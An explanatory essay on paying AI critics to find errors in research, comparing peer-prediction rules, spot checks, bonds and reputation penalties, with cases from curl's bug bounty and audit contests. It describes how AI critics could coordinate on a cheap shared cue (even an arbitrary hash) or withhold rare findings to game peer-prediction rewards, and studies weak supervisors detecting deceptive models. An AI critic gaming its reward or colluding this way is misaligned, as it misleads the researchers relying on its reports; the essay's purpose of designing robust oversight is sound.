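The simplest rule pays both critics whenever their verdicts match. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows how this can reward lying. In its example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers like a good one 85% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time. A buyer who disliked the product should still think there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will like it, so if she is paid for matching, she does better to say she liked it.

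Critics can face the same problem when flaws are rare. If critics catch only 60% of flaws, a critic that suspects a flaw in a claim can expect another critic to flag that claim only 40% of the time, so it would do better not to flag it.

Miller and colleagues' method uses each rater's report to calculate how likely a second rater is to give each possible answer. It then scores the first rater by applying a proper scoring rule to that forecast, such as the logarithm of the probability assigned to the second rater's actual answer. In the product example, a buyer who disliked the product scores an average of −0.69 for saying so and −0.75 for claiming to like it.

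The rater doesn't have to calculate anything, but the designer has to know how common good products are and how often raters like good and bad ones. The raters must also share those beliefs. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the figures from past ratings. For critics, the equivalent figures are the base rate of flaws, recall and the false-alarm rate. A designer who knows these has probably had many claims checked already.

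Under this method, honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no critic can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. But there are other equilibria. In the example with 20% flawed claims, two critics that approve everything are also in equilibrium, because either one would lose by starting to object. They average −0.15 each under the logarithmic rule, compared with −0.47 each for two honest critics.

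### Asking critics to predict each other

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes a method that doesn't require the designer to know the base rate or the error rates. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the whole group will answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted score highest. According to Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004), the method relies on people's tendency to give higher estimates of how many others share an opinion when they hold it themselves.

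This can favour a correct minority. Suppose the flaws are subtle, so critics catch only 40% of them, and critics also flag 10% of sound claims. A critic that flags a claim should expect 25% of the others to flag it, and a critic that passes it should expect 14%. If the claim is flawed, 40% of critics flag it but their average prediction is only about 19%, so "flawed" is the surprisingly common answer even though 60% of the critics said "sound". If the claim is sound, 10% flag it and the average prediction is about 15%, so "sound" is the surprisingly common answer.

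The method still assumes that the critics start from the same beliefs, and its guarantee requires a very large group. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out that such a large group isn't feasible when each task gets only a few reports. They add that a later version for small groups pays the most when everyone always gives the same answer. A designer could run hundreds of copies of one model on every claim, but the copies' mistakes wouldn't be independent.

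### The multi-task rule

Dasgupta and Ghosh's own rule needs only two critics per claim. Each critic gives a yes-or-no verdict on several claims, some of which the other critic also reviews. For a claim that both review, the reward is:

agreement on the shared claim − agreement expected across different claims

The designer estimates the second term by comparing one critic's verdicts with the other's verdicts on different claims. This removes the reward for agreement that the critics would reach without reading anything.

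Two honest critics agree on a flawed claim if both catch the flaw or both miss it, which has a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. On a sound claim, the probability is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. Over all claims:

- Agreement on the same claim is 0.2 × 0.68 + 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.792.
- Agreement on different claims is 0.24² + 0.76² = 0.635.
- The average reward is 0.792 − 0.635 = 0.157.

If both critics always object, they agree on every claim, but their verdicts also match when compared across different claims, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Two critics that object at random also average 0.

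More generally, if a share π of the claims is flawed, and both critics catch a share t of the flaws and flag a share f of the sound claims, each earns on average:

2π(1 − π)(t − f)²

The reward therefore shrinks when flaws are rare. If only 2% of the claims were flawed, honest critics would earn 0.019 instead of 0.157, and the designer would have to make each point worth about eight times as much to keep careful work worthwhile.

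Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium under this rule and that no other equilibrium pays more. The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the critic submits | What the designer must know | What the guarantee assumes about critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | A verdict | The base rate and how often critics err | They share the designer's beliefs |
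| Prelec | A verdict and a prediction of others' verdicts | Neither of these | They share the same starting beliefs, and there are very many of them |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | Verdicts on several claims | Only rough bounds on the base rate | They beat chance when they try, and can only guess when they don't |

The last assumption causes trouble, because a lazy critic may have something better to go on than a guess.

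### A cheap cue that outpays honest work

Suppose that half of the papers lack a paragraph on limitations, and that this is unrelated to whether their claims are flawed. Both critics flag every paper without the paragraph and pass the rest. Their verdicts on the same paper always match, and their verdicts on different papers match half the time, so each critic earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. That is more than three times what honest critics earn, and checking for a paragraph takes almost no work.

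Better critics wouldn't solve the problem. Even two critics that caught every flaw and never raised a false alarm would earn a reward of only 0.32. Two critics that follow a shared cue instead of reading the papers earn a higher reward than ordinary honest critics whenever the cue appears in between about 9% and 91% of papers. If one of them goes back to honest work while the other keeps following the cue, the honest critic's reward drops to 0.

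Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that this problem isn't specific to one rule. Their theorem covers any method that meets three conditions:

- It calculates rewards only from the critics' reports.
- It works without knowing how honest reports are distributed.
- It works for any group of three or more.

For every such method, there is some situation in which critics would all be better off following a cue that takes no effort to observe than working honestly. Suppose the cue has exactly the same statistical pattern as honest verdicts. The method gets the same kind of reports either way, so it must give the same rewards, but critics who follow the cue avoid the effort of reading.

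According to the theorem, such a situation exists, but critics may not always find one. Gao and colleagues describe the experimental evidence on people as mixed. Participants reported truthfully in some studies, but in another they settled on uninformative answers.

AI critics could arrive at a shared cue without planning to collude. They already share some habits. For example, the AI reviewers of the Nature-family papers repeated each other's criticisms far more often than human reviewers did. Training critics with a peer-prediction reward could reinforce whichever shared habit earned the most reward.

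One remedy is to stop rewarding information that anyone could get at a glance. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) measures how much a review reveals about another review beyond what the paper's abstract already reveals. A designer could similarly calculate expected agreement separately for papers with and without a limitations paragraph. Critics who based their reports on whether that paragraph was present would then earn 0, while honest critics would still earn 0.157.

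But the designer would have to think of the cue first. Gao and colleagues note that agents can always make one by hashing an item's description, or turning the text into an arbitrary number with a fixed formula. For example, critics could flag every paper whose title has an even number of letters. No list of superficial features would cover every such trick.

### Critics built from the same model

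Peer prediction also goes wrong when critics honestly make the same mistakes. Suppose two copies of one model always return the same verdict, right or wrong. They still catch 80% of flaws and flag 10% of sound claims, but they agree on every shared claim, so each earns 1 − 0.635 = 0.365 instead of 0.157. A critic that made no mistakes would earn only 0.224 when paired with an ordinary honest one. A laboratory that deployed the highest-scoring critic could therefore end up with the one most like its peers.

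Real models fall between identical and independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models on questions with known answers and finds that they often give the same wrong answer. Among 349 models from one collection of results, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement when both models were wrong, and sharing an architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so the problem may not go away as critics improve.

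Using critics from different developers probably helps, but it doesn't make them independent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and GPT-4.1 and the Claude models were usually confident in the wrong answers they shared. This is exploratory evidence from a small set, and not all of the overlap was statistically significant.

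How a designer runs the critics also affects whether their errors are linked. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when the model drew each answer independently. A link appeared when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Using new seeds and varied prompts for each claim should remove that link, but the same argument can still fool two copies of a model.

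Before pairing two critics, the designer can test them on claims with known answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases where at least one of two models is wrong and calculates the share where both give the same wrong answer. It runs each model five times per question, so that one unlucky answer doesn't decide the result.

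The multi-task rule can penalise a critic for noticing what others miss. Each verdict counts once towards agreement on its own claim and once towards the deduction for another, so a critic gains from objecting only if its peer is more likely to object to this claim than to a typical one. Suppose that one critic finds the 400 leaked test items in the invented paper about method A, while its peers never search training data. The peers flag 10% of leaked papers, the same rate as for sound ones, but 24% of papers overall. Reporting the leak would then earn the critic 0.28 points less, on average, than not reporting it.

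Miller and colleagues describe a similar problem with "Yes Men", who have some idea of what the boss thinks and shift their reports towards it. They suggest asking raters about each aspect separately, so that raters have no unreported information that would help predict the next report. A designer could likewise ask every critic specifically about leakage, but a critic would still lose reward by reporting a kind of flaw that nobody else knows how to find.

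### Experiments with written reviews and language models

The rules above score simple verdicts, but most criticism is text. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) uses an LLM to predict one reviewer's text from another's. A review earns more if it makes the other review easier to predict. On reviews from the ICLR conference, average scores distinguished human reviews from GPT-4's, and GPT-4's from GPT-3.5's.

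That is encouraging, but it only shows an average difference between groups of reviews, not whether any particular objection was right. A false objection that many reviewers share could also make their reviews easier to predict.

Scoring methods of this kind often need the probabilities a model gives to each word, which some providers don't release. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) tests an alternative in which an ordinary chatbot judges whether two responses come from the same source. This is easier to use with commercial models, but shared habits among critics could still make their reviews look related.

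The most extensive test so far comes from Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Several models, the participants, answer a question. A separate model, the expert, then estimates how likely participant B's answer is before and after reading participant A's. A's score is:

log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

The team argues that a better-informed answer can help predict a worse one, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. If so, a critic with a rare insight could fare better when full explanations are scored than when verdicts are.

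Qiu and colleagues also tested the method as a training signal. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over low-scoring ones, without using the correct answers. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on the direct judgments of a model with 7 billion parameters.

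Peer prediction also detected deception by participants more than 100 times the expert's size, while a model acting as an ordinary judge did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the other answers, so a misleading answer hurts its predictions more.

For a critic scheme, whether an objection is correct matters more than whether the critic meant to deceive, and there the results are less impressive:

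| Size of expert or judge | Correlation of peer-prediction score with correctness | Correlation of direct judgment with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, answers with higher peer-prediction scores were less likely to be correct. Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, and averaging scores and accuracy over whole subjects makes them look better. The correlation between these averages was 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A designer should therefore test the expert on known answers in the relevant field before trusting its scores.

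In the experiments with four participants and an expert of 7 billion parameters, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two of the four participants were deceptive. With an expert of 360 million parameters, honest answers mostly still scored higher, though the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues' theorems don't cover collusion, and the experiments didn't train participants that could exploit a shared cue.

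*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) has several models judge a generator's answers and scores the judges against each other, without further training. It reports better factual accuracy and proves that truthful reporting is each judge's best strategy. Gao and colleagues' theorem raises the question of what that proof assumes about the information judges can share.

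### How many spot checks make the cue unprofitable

If the designer can check a few claims, abandoning peer prediction may be better. Gao and colleagues propose checking a random share of reports and paying a flat fee for the rest. On the checked claims, a trusted judge replaces the second critic, and the designer rewards the critic's agreement with the judge minus the agreement expected across different claims. Planted errors can serve as some of the checks.

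Suppose that the designer pays $100 per point, a careful review costs the operator $2 in computing, and the judge is always right. On a checked claim, an honest critic agrees with the judge 88.0% of the time, and would agree across different claims 65.6% of the time. It therefore earns an average of 0.224 points, or $22.40. A critic that follows the limitations cue averages nothing, because the cue is unrelated to the flaws. If the designer checks a share s of reports, honest work pays better when:

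s × $22.40 > $2

So the designer has to check about 9% of the reports. Keeping the multi-task rule for the unchecked reports, at the same $100 per point, makes the required share much larger:

| Scheme | Share of reports to check |
|---|---|
| Flat fee for unchecked reports | 9% |
| The same, but the judge is right on only 80% of flawed claims and 80% of sound ones | 15% |
| The same as the first, but 30% of papers without the paragraph are flawed and 10% of the others | 16% |
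| Multi-task rule for unchecked reports, so that all-honest critics earn more than all-cue critics | 64% |
| Multi-task rule for unchecked reports, so that one critic gains by abandoning the cue alone | 72% |

Peer prediction requires more checks because critics who follow the cue keep earning $50 on every unchecked report, and the checks have to outweigh those earnings. Cutting the peer reward to $10 per point lowers the required checking rate from 64% to 21%, which is still higher than the flat fee requires. Gao and colleagues prove that when critics have a cue they can use to coordinate, the flat fee never needs more checks than any of the peer-prediction rules they examined.

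This contradicts two of Dasgupta and Ghosh's conclusions. They prove that even a tiny chance of being paired with a trusted rater makes honest work essentially the only equilibrium, but in their model lazy raters can't share a cue. They also call random checks wasteful at the scale needed, without giving the calculation, but that scale depends on how much is at stake in each check. At $1,000 per point, the designer needs to check only about 0.9% of reports, but the operator can then win or lose $1,000 on a single check. Gao and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that rewards, such as course grades, cost the designer nothing.

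Checking 9% of 1,000 reports means about 90 checks, or 45 working days if each takes an expert half a day. Gao and colleagues cite a system by de Alfaro and colleagues that spreads the effect of each check further. It arranges student graders in a tree, checks only those at the top against trusted grades, and compares the rest with their peers. This gives every grader a reason to be honest, provided they know which layer they are in.

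Peer prediction may still be worth using in training because it gives a model some signal on every claim, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiment, whereas a flat reward gives it nothing to learn from on unchecked claims. A developer who uses peer-prediction scores should keep some checked claims out of training and stop if accuracy on them falls while the scores rise.

The designer can also use agreement between critics to decide what to check. When two critics disagree, at least one is wrong, so a check is bound to find a mistake. But the designer should keep checking some agreements at random, because critics that follow a shared cue never disagree.

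Spot checks work only if the critic can't tell which claims the judge can check. Gao and colleagues assume that critics use the same strategy on every item. A critic might instead read carefully when a claim depends on public code and follow a cue when it depends on private data or a historian's interpretation. Checking more of the claims that depend on public code wouldn't make the critic's reports on the others more reliable.

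## Deposits, bonds and reputation penalties

Volunteers who maintain open-source software have been dealing with machine-written objections for several years. Anyone can ask a chatbot to find a security flaw in a program, paste the answer into a report and hope for a bounty. The maintainers then have to work out whether the flaw exists. A sender who loses nothing by filing a false report has little reason to check it first.

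### What happened at curl

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. In April 2019 the project began paying for reports of vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a platform that runs such programmes. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described the results in a series of blog posts, including daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

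| Period | Did curl pay? | Reports that were real vulnerabilities | Number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five and a half years | Yes | About 15% | 477 in total |
| 2025 | Yes | Under 5% | About two a week by July |
| Spring 2026 | No | 15–16% | About double the 2025 rate |

In 2025, three or four members of the security team reviewed each report, usually spending about half an hour each but sometimes as long as three hours. If three people spend half an hour on each report and 5% of reports identify a real vulnerability, the team spends about 28 person-hours on the other reports for each one that does. At 15%, it spends about eight.

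The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved reporting to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. The number of reports had fallen after the bounty ended but soon rose above its old level, and the reports were much better.

The better reports may not be due to the end of the bounty. When asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that it had changed nothing and "the tooling changed". Money can't fully explain the earlier flood of reports either. Stenberg suspects that it was a big part of the cause, but he also reports on daniel.haxx.se that Ruby, Node and Rails kept paying bounties and saw no meaningful increase in reports.

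The team now has too many reports that are true but minor. By May 2026 it was getting more than one report a day, according to daniel.haxx.se's *The pressure*, and it accepted none in July. In one batch of 45 AI findings described on daniel.haxx.se, 36 were ordinary bugs and about five were vulnerabilities. Three weren't bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. If reporters lost a deposit only for false claims, they would have lost it on about four of the 45.

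The project's latest remedy is to share the work by letting anyone comment on reports of low or medium severity in a public tracker, as daniel.haxx.se's *Scrutinize our assessments* explains. The policy's start date is 26 October 2026, and reports of more serious flaws stay private.

### Fees, deposits and reputation scores

Stenberg considered charging people to submit reports, with a refund for proper ones, but decided against it. Handling international payments and disputed charges would be more work for the team, and a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws. curl's experience is therefore not evidence of how well a deposit works.

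Sherlock, a company that checks smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that often control money), uses deposits in its bug bounties. Under the rules, someone who reports a publicly known bug loses the deposit and gets no payout. An early design note for Sherlock's contests, *Potential judging setup*, suggested that each competitor might eventually deposit 20 USDC, or about $20, "so people have something to lose".

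HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation when a project closes a report as "not applicable". Stenberg found that this only mildly deterred established users and did not stop new ones, who could open another account. Some reporters also argued that their reports should be labelled "informative" instead, which carries no penalty. LWN also reports that he asked people to declare AI use, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Public shaming worked somewhat better but did not end the false reports.

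Code4rena, which runs contests to find flaws in smart contracts, attaches more consequences to reputation. Poor submissions lower a competitor's score, called "signal". Under its *Submission limits*, Code4rena caps submissions from people with low or no signal. To remove the cap, they need a signal of at least 0.4 and must verify their identity and tax information. For most contests on Ethereum-style contracts, Code4rena also requires a runnable proof with each serious finding, except from people with a signal of 0.4 or more.

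A research scheme could copy this by letting critics with good records file more objections and requiring more evidence from new critics. Code4rena doesn't report how much its rules reduced false submissions, so the case for them is mostly theoretical.

### How audit contests pay for severity and duplicates

Code4rena and its competitor Cantina both give 10 points for a high-severity flaw and 3 for a medium one, and divide a prize pool according to points. If several people find the same flaw, each gets less. Under Code4rena's *Awarding* rules, each of n finders of a high-severity flaw gets:

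10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ / n

Cantina's documentation gives the formula 10 / (1 + 0.8(n − 1)), but its worked examples fit 10 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ / n instead. The difference matters:

| Rule | One finder | Two finders | Three finders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code4rena | 10 | 4.25 each, 8.5 in total | 2.4 each, 7.2 in total |
| Cantina's formula | 10 | 5.6 each, 11.1 in total | 3.8 each, 11.5 in total |
| Cantina's examples | 10 | 4.5 each, 9.0 in total | 2.7 each, 8.1 in total |

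Under Cantina's stated formula, the only person to find a flaw could raise their score from 10 to 11.1 by filing it again from a second account, but doing so would lose them points under the other two rules.

But under Code4rena's rule, a second account can still increase a finder's award if somebody else has found the same flaw. Two honest finders get 4.25 points each. If one of them files from two accounts, that person gets 4.8 points in total and the other gets 2.4. These figures leave out the 30% bonus that Code4rena gives the best report of each flaw. A duplicate discount therefore can't replace identity checks. Code4rena lacked those checks in its early days, when any anonymous user could register, according to Electisec.

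The discount strongly favours rare finds. In Code4rena's sample calculation, the only finder of one serious flaw receives about $4,800, while each person with full credit for a flaw described in 19 reports receives about $17. This discount may be too steep for research papers. If every critic expects others to notice that test items leaked, none has much reason to spend time documenting the leak. A designer could guarantee a minimum payment for the best report of a serious error.

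Code4rena's treatment of minor flaws is probably more useful for research. Each competitor must put all low-severity findings into a single report, and only the three best reports earn anything. Under a similar rule, a critic could mention wrong axis labels without making the judge open a separate case for each one.

### How large a bond must be

Suppose a critic posts a bond D with each objection. If the judge upholds the objection, the critic gets the bond back plus a bounty B. If the judge rejects it, the critic loses the bond. The judge is right with probability q, whether or not the objection is valid.

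A baseless objection succeeds only when the judge makes a mistake, so it earns on average:

(1 − q)B − qD

This is negative, and the objection loses money, only if:

D > B(1 − q)/q

A valid objection earns qB − (1 − q)D on average. With a bounty of 100, the figures are:

| Judge is right | Smallest bond that stops baseless objections from paying | Average earnings from a valid objection at that bond |
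|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 95 |
| 90% | 11 | 89 |
| 80% | 25 | 75 |
| 60% | 67 | 33 |
| 50% | 100 | 0 |

When the judge is less accurate, honest critics need a larger bond and are more likely to lose it. A valid objection earns (2q − 1)(B + D) more on average than a baseless one. At q = 0.5 this difference is zero whatever the bond, so any bond that deters baseless objections deters valid ones just as much.

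If the judge's error rates differ for valid and invalid objections, the minimum bond depends only on how often the judge upholds invalid ones. When the judge upholds 5% of invalid objections, the minimum bond is just over 5, even if the judge also rejects 20% of valid ones. A valid objection would then earn about 79 on average.

The minimum bond deters only objections that the critic knows to be baseless. Suppose q = 0.8 and D = 25, and a critic submits a guess that has a 5% chance of being valid. The judge will uphold it 23% of the time, so the critic still earns nearly 4 on average. To raise the reporting threshold to 50%, the bond has to equal the bounty. This is true for any judge who is right more than half the time, because an objection with an even chance of being valid also has an even chance of being upheld.

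A bond also relies on critics knowing how sure they should be. Stenberg thinks many people who sent curl false reports believed they were helping. Someone who believes a chatbot's invented flaw is real will post the deposit and lose it, and may stop only after losing a few deposits.

Better evidence reduces the bond that a designer needs. If a script lets the judge rule correctly 99% of the time, a bond of just over 1 is enough for a bounty of 100. The designer could ask for a small bond when the critic supplies runnable evidence and a larger one when it doesn't.

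### Bonds that grow with each round

Some blockchain systems require a larger bond each time someone disputes an answer. In Reality.eth, a service that settles questions for other blockchain programs, someone posts an answer with a bond. Anyone who disagrees can post a different answer with a bond at least twice as large. If nobody responds before the deadline, the latest answer stands. Users can also pay an outside arbitrator to decide.

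A critic scheme could work the same way. Suppose the critic posts a bond of 25 to claim an error, the author posts 50 to deny it, and the critic posts another 100. A judge who is right 80% of the time then decides the dispute. If the critic wins, it gets its own bonds back and receives the author's 50 plus a bounty of 100. If it loses, it forfeits its bonds, which total 125.

| | Single bond of 25 | After the two extra bonds |
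|---|---|---|
| Valid objection | 75 | 95 |
| Baseless objection | 0 | −70 |

The growing bonds separate the two kinds of objection much better, and many disputes would end before reaching the judge because one side wouldn't want to risk more. But the richer side can win by posting a bond that the other can't match. If the author posts 200, the critic has to post another 400. The designer should therefore limit the number of rounds and let either side go to the judge without posting the next bond.

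Appeals without a bond can take a long time. In February 2026, somebody challenged curl's decision not to classify a bug as a vulnerability. MITRE, which handles such disputes, asked curl for its reasons three times and agreed with curl in June. The challenger had no deposit to lose. A modest bond, refunded if the appeal succeeds or raises a reasonable question, might discourage weak appeals without blocking good ones.

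### Who loses when an AI critic is wrong

An AI critic can't lose money of its own, so the designer has to decide who or what bears the penalty.

A cash bond gives a critic's operator a reason to choose a better model, change the prompt or add a checking step. AgentArena, a contest for AI agents that audit code, pays rewards to the people who build the agents, and in a scheme with bonds the same people should pay for failed objections. The bond has little effect if one laboratory runs both the critic and the scheme, because the money only moves between its own budgets.

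A critic could deposit part of its computing budget with each objection and get it back if the judge upholds the objection. This limits flooding even if the critic ignores its budget. But a critic that loses several deposits because the judge wrongly rejects valid objections will have less computing left to check the next one, so its later work may get worse. It's safer to limit the number of objections and leave the computing budget unchanged.

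A research organisation could give more papers to critics with good records. Sherlock does something similar with Audit Engine, a service that combines several AI and human reviewers and, according to Sherlock's documentation, has replaced its audit contests. Sherlock measures each participant's precision, coverage, overlap with others and additional contribution, and uses the results to help plan later reviews. The prospect of fewer assignments won't deter an operator who plans to retire the agent soon, and an agent's old record may be a poor guide to its performance after its model or prompt changes.

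A developer who subtracts the bond from the reward during training is penalising false alarms. The critic can't run out of money or open a new account, so the developer can ignore both risks when choosing the penalty. But the judge's mistakes still affect training. At q = 0.6, the judge penalises 40% of valid objections, so the developer will need many more examples to teach the critic to tell valid objections from spurious ones.

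A cash bond and a record of past performance are probably the most useful penalties for a critic run by outside operators. A developer training its own critic can penalize spurious objections through the training reward and doesn't need a bond.

### New accounts and critics who can't afford the bond

A reputation penalty costs an operator only the difference in value between the old account and a new one. If an established critic expects to earn $300 more than a newcomer would while the newcomer builds up a record, losing the account costs about $300. The loss is zero if newcomers have the same privileges as everyone else.

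Reputation penalties work only if new accounts are worth less than established ones, which is unfair to honest newcomers. Capping objections per account isn't enough, since an operator with 100 accounts and a cap of five can still file 500. The designer can instead apply the cap to each verified operator and let new operators bring a record from other platforms. Code4rena, for example, lets some leading auditors from other platforms start with the limits of a high-signal user for their first three contests.

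A deposit doesn't depend on identity, because a new account has to pay it too. But the same $67 may be trivial for a company and too much for a student. Suppose a critic can afford only two $67 bonds and files two valid objections. If the judge is right 60% of the time, the critic has a 16% chance of losing both bonds, and then it can't file a third objection, even a valid one.

The designer could let each verified operator have one or two objections pending without a bond and take any penalty from later earnings. A university or a charity could also post bonds for critics it trusts. Low barriers can be valuable. In September 2026, for example, a researcher at Anthropic used an AI scanner to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time and reported it with a reproducible test. The curl team confirmed it within hours, although it was no longer paying for reports.

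### Authors who can punish their critics

On HackerOne, the project that receives a report also decides how to close it, which determines whether the reporter loses reputation. A project embarrassed by a valid report could abuse this power, and the temptation is greater if the project also keeps the deposit. If an author judges objections to their own work and keeps a forfeited bond of 67, rejecting a valid objection spares them a correction and earns them 67.

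Forfeited bonds should therefore go into a common fund that pays for judging, and an independent judge should rule on both the objection and the penalty. In the growing-bond example, the author's 50 can still go to the critic, because the judge decides who gets it. Code4rena usefully requires a judge to get the support of two other judges before imposing a penalty based on a competitor's conduct, except in cases of spam.

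Publishing rejected objections lets outsiders spot unfair rulings. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says the project discloses all reports, valid or not. But a public record makes honest mistakes permanent, and an author could use it against a critic later. The designer could publish each objection and its ruling with a pseudonym in place of the critic's name, while the scheme's staff keep a record of the critic's real identity to enforce limits.

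Pseudonyms won't prevent every kind of retaliation. An operator that relies on a laboratory's models may hesitate to object to that laboratory's papers, and people in a small field may guess who wrote an objection from its content. An independent organisation could file serious objections on a critic's behalf and post the bond for them.

### Reputation built on easy finds

If reputation is the share of a critic's objections that judges uphold, the easiest way to build it is to report obvious errors. Suppose critics keep their privileges as long as they score at least 0.4. A critic that has reported 40 misprinted numbers, all upheld, can file 60 baseless objections without losing its privileges. A critic that works on difficult proofs and wins half its cases will also score much lower than one that only checks arithmetic.

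Code4rena limits rewards for easy finds by running an AI auditor called V12 on the code in each contest and sharing its results, usually within two days. Competitors earn nothing for reporting the same flaws. A research scheme could run a standard critic on every paper first and give other critics neither money nor reputation for reporting anything it finds. The designer would still need to check those findings, since the standard critic will make mistakes.

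Code4rena also gives a bonus to the competitor with the most rare finds. Only flaws with fewer than five reports count, and each flaw's points are divided by the number of reports. A similar weighting would make a reputation for finding hidden leaks worth more than one for finding typos. But an error may be rare only because nobody else thought it was worth reporting, so the score should also depend on how much the error affects the paper's conclusion.

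Keeping separate records for different kinds of objection also helps, because a critic then can't use a good record on arithmetic to avoid posting a bond on a doubtful claim about a missing control. Recent rulings should count for more than old ones. Even a critic with an excellent record should lose something when it files a baseless objection. Otherwise it could use its reputation to file a few very damaging ones without penalty.
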